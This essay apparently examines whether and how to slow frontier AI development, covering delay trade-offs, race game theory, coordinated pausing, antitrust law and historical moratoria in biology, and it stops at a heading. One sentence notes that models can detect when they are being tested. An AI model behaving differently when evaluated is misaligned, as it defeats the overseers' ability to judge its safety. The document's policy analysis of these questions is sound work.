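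Existing models would stay in use during a slowdown, and Rodriguez argues that they could still transform science and medicine. Grace suggests that specialised medical systems might deliver much of what people hope for from general ones. Waiting would then sacrifice fewer benefits, though it would still delay a cure for ageing if only superintelligence could find one. Caution in medicine can do enormous harm. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. She uses the case to show that societies often hold back valuable technologies, but it's also a good reason to ask who would be harmed by a delay in AI development.

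Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay lowers the total risk if AI is a greater threat than all the others combined, and tends to raise it if AI is a smaller one.

### Waiting for better models to study

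If safety researchers learn the most from the newest models, a year of delay may be more useful later. Grace raised this possibility in 2022, suggesting that a developer who can manage only a limited slowdown might do better to save it until AI is more advanced. Bostrom builds the idea into a second model. He assumes that safety improves at a moderate rate before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because researchers have to work with weaker systems. Once they have AGI, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and slower progress after that as they run out of easier problems.

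The best policy in many of his scenarios is to reach AGI and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner. He also worries that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

Bostrom's advice is difficult to follow because there will always be more to learn from the next model, so a developer could justify putting off a slowdown at every stage. The developer would also have to recognise the right moment to slow down, which is harder when models can detect that they are being tested. Gan's model also separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. A pause stops the first danger while it lasts, but Gan notes that a late pause can't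 repair anything that went wrong before it began.

Pacing avoids part of this dilemma. Researchers would still get new models to study and would have longer with each one. Amodei's plan has this advantage over the kind of pause proposed in 2023.

### The computing overhang

Companies might keep building data centres during a pause. Developers would then have far more computing power when the pause ended than when it began, and could use it all at once. Critics of a pause call this accumulated computing power a computing overhang. Bostrom fears that the resulting jump in AI capabilities would be more dangerous than steady progress, and that the world would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

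In Gan's model, computing power grows fourfold in a year, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a year's pause, a laboratory that went back to spending half its computing power on better models would therefore advance twice as fast as it would have at the same stage of development without the pause.

The same growth can help with safety. Gan shows that a laboratory starting a year late could follow its original schedule by using an eighth of its computing power for this research instead of half. The rest would be free for safety work or customers. This deals with the overhang only if the limit continues after the pause, so a regulator would have to control the restart as well as the stop. Gan models only one laboratory, and better algorithms discovered elsewhere in the meantime could still cause a jump.

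Grace considered a related argument for going faster. If money for hardware grows at a fixed rate, using it up now might force slower progress later, when the systems are more dangerous. She thought this could turn out either way.

### Less careful rivals

Competition also limits the extra time, because a careful developer that stops may let a careless one overtake it. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The question is then whether a year is long enough to make the technology safe.

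In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so an extra year would give the laboratory 30 months in total. Without safety research, the final model's monthly risk of catastrophe would be about 57 times a proposed limit. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, it would need at least 17.2 months to reduce the risk to that limit. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the 30-month deadline.

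One workable plan puts all computing power into safety first and then follows the original development path. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures illustrate the trade-off but are poor evidence of its size, because Gan based them on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements.

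A careful developer's safety work can protect people even if its rival wins. In one of Grace's models, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half of the careful developer's safety work benefits the rival too. The careful developer does best in this model by putting all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This result depends on the rival being able and willing to use the research. Grace considers her models rough and mainly wants to show that the case for racing isn't obvious.

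Amodei also wants to slow China down by limiting its access to chips and by better protecting models against theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures worked, they would give the leading companies more time.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rather prepare society for AI than restrict its development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. To make society more resilient, they favour better cyberdefence, monitoring of incidents and other protections that work whichever model an attacker uses. They also object that limiting advanced AI to a few developers is hard to enforce and creates single points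 of failure, since everyone then depends on those developers to get safety right.

This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone. Slowing down an AI company doesn't fix a hospital's software, and fixing that software also protects the hospital from human attackers. But hospitals and governments need time to build defences, so slower development could make a policy of resilience more effective. Resilience works best for accidents that people can recover from. It offers much less protection against a permanent loss of control, which is what Amodei and Bostrom are mainly trying to avoid.

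Policymakers can prepare for a slowdown without knowing how close that danger is. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, accept that slowing down could delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. They therefore recommend steps that would do little harm if the fears are exaggerated, but would make it possible to slow automated AI research if the risks are serious.

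## Why is it hard for one company to slow down alone?

The leaders of an AI company may believe that extra time would make AI safer and still not take it, because a rival that keeps going could take customers, staff and influence from them. Axios reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" blamed "intense competitive pressure" for preventing any laboratory from slowing down by itself. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

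### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The table gives invented payoffs, and A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A goes fast** | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between going fast and being careful. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 10 by going fast and 8 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 3 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had been careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

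This version leaves out the danger that haste causes a catastrophe and leaves both companies with nothing. If the chance of that is q whenever either company goes fast, both expected payoffs are multiplied by (1 − q). A company that goes fast against a careful rival then expects 10(1 − q), which is less than the 8 it would get by also being careful if q is above 20%. Mutual care is then stable, meaning that neither company gains by abandoning it.

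Both companies going fast is also a stable outcome. If its rival goes fast, a company can expect a payoff of 3(1 − q) from going fast too and 1(1 − q) from holding back, so it should always go fast. Holding back wouldn't remove the danger its rival has already created. This result depends on the second fast company adding little risk. If one fast company created a 20% risk, holding back alone would be the better choice only if two fast companies created a risk above about 73%.

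Each company's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. It should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above (1 − q)/(4q). This threshold is 75% when q is 25%, and falls to 25% when q is 50%.

The companies also need similar beliefs about the risk. Suppose A thinks q is 40% and B thinks it's 10%. B expects a payoff of 9 from going fast against a careful rival, so it goes fast. If A knows this, A goes fast too, even though it believes the race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If evidence persuaded B of the danger, both companies could choose to be careful, but A would still want proof that B was doing so, the kind of proof Altman and Brockman complained of lacking.

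### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

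A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

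s = µ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by skimping on precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
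|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does giving teams more information about each other. When all the teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and therefore a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that can't see how close their rivals are have less reason to reduce safety.

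However, adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. When enmity and µ are both low, making everyone's capabilities public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

The two companies in the earlier game needed to know more about how careful the other was, but in this race the teams learn how capable their rivals are, which makes the race worse. An embedded evaluator could therefore help by reporting on a company's safeguards without revealing its capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that complete secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

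Their model has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months. The model is therefore more useful for showing which conditions make a race dangerous than for estimating how dangerous it is.

### How close the race is

The gaps between leading AI developers are worryingly small by this standard. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6–12 months. Public rankings also let everyone see how small the gaps are. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

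Xataka's *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días* reports that Google's Carbon led other AI models for thirteen days, while only selected companies and security analysts could use it. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place with a score of 65. Google opened Carbon to paying subscribers the next day, and Xataka thought Anthropic's release had forced it to. Carbon's introductory price was a quarter of Fable 5.2's.

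TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates these two releases to 9 and 10 November. Google then released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th, and OpenAI released two models on the 17th. Anthropic had put off training its next model until January. But it also released its best model that November, so this doesn't yet show that a careful company falls behind. Any disadvantage from the delay would appear only when the next generation of models arrives.

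By August 2026, several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had held models back without a formal agreement. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares that month to a caution period in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody overtakes. It also mentions less flattering possible explanations, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before selling shares to the public. The lull was over by November.

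### What investors want

Investors are often thought to oppose any slowdown, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its delay, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The announcement clearly didn't cause a collapse, but we can't tell how much of the rise came from the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

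If one laboratory overtook another, some large investors would also lose less than the laboratory that fell behind. Siegler notes that Microsoft and Amazon each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Investors like these might accept a slowdown that covered every laboratory. They would also have a financial reason to want less competition between the companies they have invested in, which is partly why competition lawyers are suspicious of such a slowdown.

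### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a way for companies to stop without falling behind one another. They wrote in 2023, when both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models. It also stops publishing related research.
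3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

The third step addresses the problem in the two-company game, because a developer that finds a danger no longer has to stop while its rivals continue. The companies can also disagree beforehand about how likely a catastrophe is, as long as they agree on which test result should make them stop.

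Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could pause together. In the weakest, they pause voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they sign a contract to pause, with penalties for breaking it. In a third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells everyone when to stop and restart. In the strictest, the law requires them to pause. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor offers the best mix of effectiveness and feasibility for now, though they want a legal requirement eventually.

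Companies could still abuse the scheme. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one might do so to catch up. Developers could train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. A company with a very profitable model might also prefer to break the contract and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties large and tying them to revenue.

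### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Competition law creates another difficulty. In the first version of the game, two companies that agree to be careful raise their payoffs from 3 to 8 each. The payoffs could be the same for two companies that agree to keep better products off the market so that they can charge more for old ones. The table leaves out their customers, whom competition law is meant to protect.

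In the United States, the main obstacle to companies slowing down together is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" could be treated as illegal without that weighing. Companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own schedules would be in a much better legal position.

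An agreement between companies to slow down may be illegal even if its motive is good. Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may reject a public-interest defence if they find that a scheme harms competition. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with each other, and let an auditor pass on test results. But a company acting independently has less assurance that its rivals will also stop. And if an auditor tells every rival to stop at once, a court might treat that as much the same thing as an agreement between them.

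Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Regulators responded coolly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the rules might protect the existing leaders from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

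Critics of an antitrust exemption argue that companies don't need one for genuine safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. That argument is persuasive for sharing test methods or warnings about attacks. But Mondaq notes that the government's 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, which some see as a model, doesn't settle whether rivals can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

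Clearer antitrust guidance from regulators may be the most realistic compromise. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, but many welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer may not last. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department reopened this service in July 2026 and the next month withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Customers or competitors can also sue, even if the government does not. On 18 September 2026 a plaintiff filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly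 argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying it rather than making a deal with each other.

### Can a careful leader pull others up?

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice and publishes what it learns. Talented people then choose to work there, and competitors copy the practice to attract them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

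Before we include the risk of catastrophe, going fast in the two-company game earns two points more than being careful, whatever the rival does. If careful companies gained more than two points from better recruits and loyal customers, both would choose to be careful without any agreement.

There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. For example, Altman promised to host embedded evaluators after Anthropic committed to doing so. But hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead by delaying training, and it is easier for recruits to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. I therefore expect the race to the top to spread evaluators and published methods much more readily than long delays.

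Critics reply that a careful leader also speeds up the race. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works better for the company in front, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some argue the company has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Their complaint fits what happened in November, when Google widened access to Carbon a day after Anthropic took the lead.

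The race model also partly supports the critics, because a new team usually makes the race more dangerous. But every team in that model has the same motives, so it can't show what happens when one team persuades the others to be more careful. Amodei claims that the risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and the fact that other companies copied its easy safety practices isn't enough to establish the claim if Anthropic also shortened the time available for harder ones.

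### The China argument

Even if American companies could agree to slow down, or Congress made them, Chinese companies could continue. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear giving the lead in AI to China, where developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. Amodei says he rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states must be stopped from building powerful AI first. If a lead in AI brought lasting military or political power, losing that lead might be as hard to reverse as an AI accident.

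Alaga and Schuett thought the concern about China catching up was overblown. They argued that a pause would be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, that American export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared punishment by the Communist Party. The last reason is much weaker now that Chinese companies regularly release competitive models. Export controls still matter, though they haven't stopped the gap from closing.

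Whether a pause is short enough to preserve the American lead over China depends on the size of that lead. If American companies are 6–12 months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about 12–23% of it. Repeated delays could use up all of it, unless Chinese progress also slowed. Chinese progress might slow somewhat, because developers who learn from American models would have fewer new ones to learn from.

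The argument also depends on how bad a Chinese success would be compared with a catastrophe, represented in the race model as the enmity e. Someone who considers the two equally bad should accept a great deal of risk to win, while someone who thinks a safe Chinese system would be much better than a catastrophe should accept less. Chinese leaders can reason the same way about an American success, and each side's haste then gives the other a reason to hurry. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

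The China argument is therefore a stronger case for seeking an agreement with China, and for keeping any slowdown short without one, than for rejecting all delay. It also helps explain why American executives prefer a national rule to slowing down alone. A company that stops by itself may have only a few months before an American rival overtakes it, but a rule covering all American companies could let them slow down for as long as the country stays ahead of China.

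## What happened when biologists restrained their own research?

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, tried restraining his own research alone half a century before AI companies discussed doing the same. In 1970 he proposed joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. It alarmed the biologist Robert Pollack, who feared that the combined DNA would get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off on the experiment because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

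Berg's decision did not stop others. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen spliced together DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy it. Other scientists soon began requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into a bacterium. Berg recalled being "really shocked" that some of them were planning the same type of tumour-virus experiment he had given up two years earlier, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

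### Two types of experiment to put off

Biologists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In a letter to the journal *Science* in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

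1. Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains didn't already have it.
2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

The biologists asked only for careful thought before a third type of experiment, which put animal DNA into bacteria. In the interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments*, Berg said that nobody could claim every experiment was dangerous, but that certain types might be.

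The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. It wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists who stopped work in July knew roughly when their colleagues would reconsider the halt. Boyer and Cohen both signed, although few people had more to gain from using the new method freely.

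### Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan reports that the organisers invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms.

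Participants at the Asilomar conference decided that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, which it described as provisional.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
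| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it won't be much more harmful than its parent | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The harm to people or the environment could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

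Some experiments remained off limits because the participants thought no existing laboratory could contain them. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

The weakened hosts were the most original part of the scheme. Walls and gloves fail when people are careless, but a bacterium that can't survive outside a laboratory should die if it escapes. Participants thought such bacteria could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they promised to share improved strains freely. Careful scientists would then have a practical way to keep working, and so would their competitors.

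The agreement wasn't unanimous. Katja Grace, who later wrote the 2022 essay on slowing AI, studied the meeting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), she reports that Cohen voted against the organisers' document, as did James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. The organisers also kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. This helped them reach agreement but added to the later complaint that experts had decided too much without the public.

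### From guidelines to exemptions

An NIH committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Turning them into formal guidelines took another sixteen months. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on public hearings. He recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold" on scientists by the time he issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

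The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. P1 required standard laboratory practice, and P4 required the airlocks and showers used for the deadliest known microbes. At EK2, scientists had to use *E. coli* so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

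Fredrickson writes that the guidelines needed revising within six months, but NIH had included no procedure for revising them. The guidelines stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced. Researchers were particularly annoyed that every change to an ongoing project needed NIH's prior approval. Environmental groups also sued. In one case the plaintiffs tried to block an experiment intended to measure the risk, and a judge refused in March 1978. If the plaintiffs had won, the rules would have stayed strict because NIH would have lacked the evidence needed to relax them.

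The revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments and finally included a way to make further changes. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes what followed. NIH lowered the requirements twice in 1980. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. That July NIH exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that scientists used in about 80% of studies. The committee disagreed with Baltimore, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

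### Why scientists complied

Cook-Deegan knows of no violation during the voluntary pause, even though many scientists had protested against it. Several things made the request easy to accept. The pause covered a short list of experiments, lasted about seven months and was proposed by the leaders of the field, who were giving up their own work. Only "several groups" were planning such experiments, according to the 1974 letter, so a laboratory that carried on could hardly have published its results without its rivals noticing. The scientists also had a personal reason to comply, since they and their staff would be the first people a new microbe infected.

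Once guidelines replaced the pause, funding became a stronger reason to comply, because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. Scientists also feared harsher regulation. Members of Congress introduced a dozen or more bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, though none became law. Cities began passing their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, where citizens reviewed the research at Harvard. Cook-Deegan thinks researchers understood that a breach could lose them public trust and endanger the whole field.

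Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had helped draft the guidelines, complied with them even though he considered the dangers "imaginary". When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators found missing paperwork but no unsafe work, and his staff agreed that he had followed the rules, though he openly disliked them.

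The first known breach came in 1977, when several teams were racing to copy the gene for insulin. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich used a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but its director hadn't yet certified. Cook-Deegan considers the mistake inadvertent at first, but by the time Ullrich confirmed his success, he had known for almost a month that the plasmid wasn't certified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically worse and less safe. The university announced its success in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science* made public that September.

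Martin Cline's breach in 1980 was deliberate. Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting genes into patients' cells. His university's review committee had been considering a proposal for a year when he went ahead in Israel and Italy, using recombinant DNA that he hadn't disclosed to the Israeli reviewers. He lost his post as department chair and several grants. The Departmental Appeals Board, a federal panel, upheld NIH's decision to withhold $162,283 from one of those grants (*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340*, 1982). NIH could punish Cline afterward, but it had no way to stop him in another country.

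### Did they overestimate the danger?

Johnson reports that by 1982 many people believed early risk estimates had been exaggerated. Grace goes further and concludes that the dangers Asilomar was meant to avert were "close to non-existent". On this view, biologists frightened the public, delayed useful experiments and spent years removing rules they had never needed.

Defenders reply that nobody knew this in 1974. The Asilomar participants acknowledged that many hazards might turn out to be smaller or less likely than they suspected. Grace argues that a scientist can think a disaster unlikely and still reasonably take precautions against it. Fredrickson, who had to deal with the resulting lawsuits and hearings, still called uncertainty "a compelling reason for caution".

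That defence works for the pause but less well for the rules that followed. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists should have consulted more specialists in infectious disease, who better understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Some of the missing knowledge was therefore available in a neighbouring field. A seven-month halt was a modest response to ignorance, but the guidelines stayed nearly frozen for two and a half years, partly as a result of asking the wrong experts and forgetting to plan for revision.

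The low risk also makes Asilomar a poor test of whether such precautions work, though the scientists showed they could agree on precautions and follow them. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She imagines that dangerous organisms escape once a month and that better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. This would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if it destroyed civilisation, the world would gain about a month.

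### Bird flu: a pause without an agreed test

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, an essay by a biotechnology company, counts four mutations in one of the studies. The danger was more concrete than in 1974, because H5N1 had already killed hundreds of people and the scientists were deliberately making it spread more easily.

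In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments decide on safety rules, which several governments did. But the researchers hadn't said what finding would show that the work was too dangerous to resume. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams published their results in full during the pause, after a US advisory board withdrew its advice to leave out key details. No signatory is publicly known to have broken the pause, though the most controversial experiments were over before it began.

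The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and other dangerous microbes. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research makes a microbe more capable, for example by helping it spread or cause disease. During the pause, which lasted until December 2017, consultants produced a long assessment of the risks and benefits, and officials wrote a review process for future projects. The assessment improved the list of things that could go wrong, but it couldn't determine how often they would, because laboratories kept poor records of accidents.

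A funding pause doesn't bind scientists who get their money elsewhere, and it depends on how officials define the work it covers. The government could only ask privately funded scientists to join in, and it had no authority over foreign laboratories it didn't fund. Officials exempted some of the projects they had stopped, and they decided that US-funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause. Critics later called that research gain-of-function work, and NIH disputed it. Neither side could cite a boundary as clear as the lists of 1974 and 1975.

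In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, to suspend it in the United States, and to replace the existing policy within 120 days. By then biologists had been arguing about the same kind of experiment for more than thirteen years. The recombinant DNA rules had loosened in about five years, largely because evidence reduced the fear. With H5N1, scientists were trying to produce the property people feared, so further experiments could hardly show that it was harmless.

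### Gene-edited children

Biologists began discussing heritable changes to human DNA long before anyone could make them safely. In 1985 NIH's committee rejected a campaign group's call for an outright ban and announced instead that it would "not at present entertain" proposals for such changes. Germany made the changes a crime. Cook-Deegan preferred the American wording because a committee can change its mind more easily than a parliament. His example was a technique that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own genes. The people who wrote the bans hadn't foreseen this technique, and the German law would probably have made it criminal even if it proved safe.

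Neither approach prevented the first births of gene-edited children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison after finding that his team had forged ethical approval documents. Some scientists abroad had known about his plans but hadn't alerted the authorities. Cline had also evaded reviewers, but his patients could consent and their children wouldn't inherit the change. He Jiankui's breach was harder to remedy because the twins' edits couldn't be undone.

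In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to create children. They suggested that governments allow no such uses for an initial period of perhaps five years, then permit a particular use only after public notice, an assessment of the reasons for it and broad agreement in society. The moratorium would not have covered laboratory research. Governments never adopted a joint moratorium in that form, but Asimov reports that more than 70 countries outlaw heritable editing. US law also prevents the federal drug regulator from considering applications to try it.

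The laboratory work that continued produced good reasons to wait. Researchers found in 2020 that editing human embryos could delete long stretches of DNA or even a whole chromosome, damage that simpler tests missed. In 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium, while several new American companies said they wanted to develop embryo editing. Researchers may eventually answer the technical questions, but making the technique accurate won't remove the objection that parents shouldn't choose their descendants' genes.

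### A warning before the technology exists

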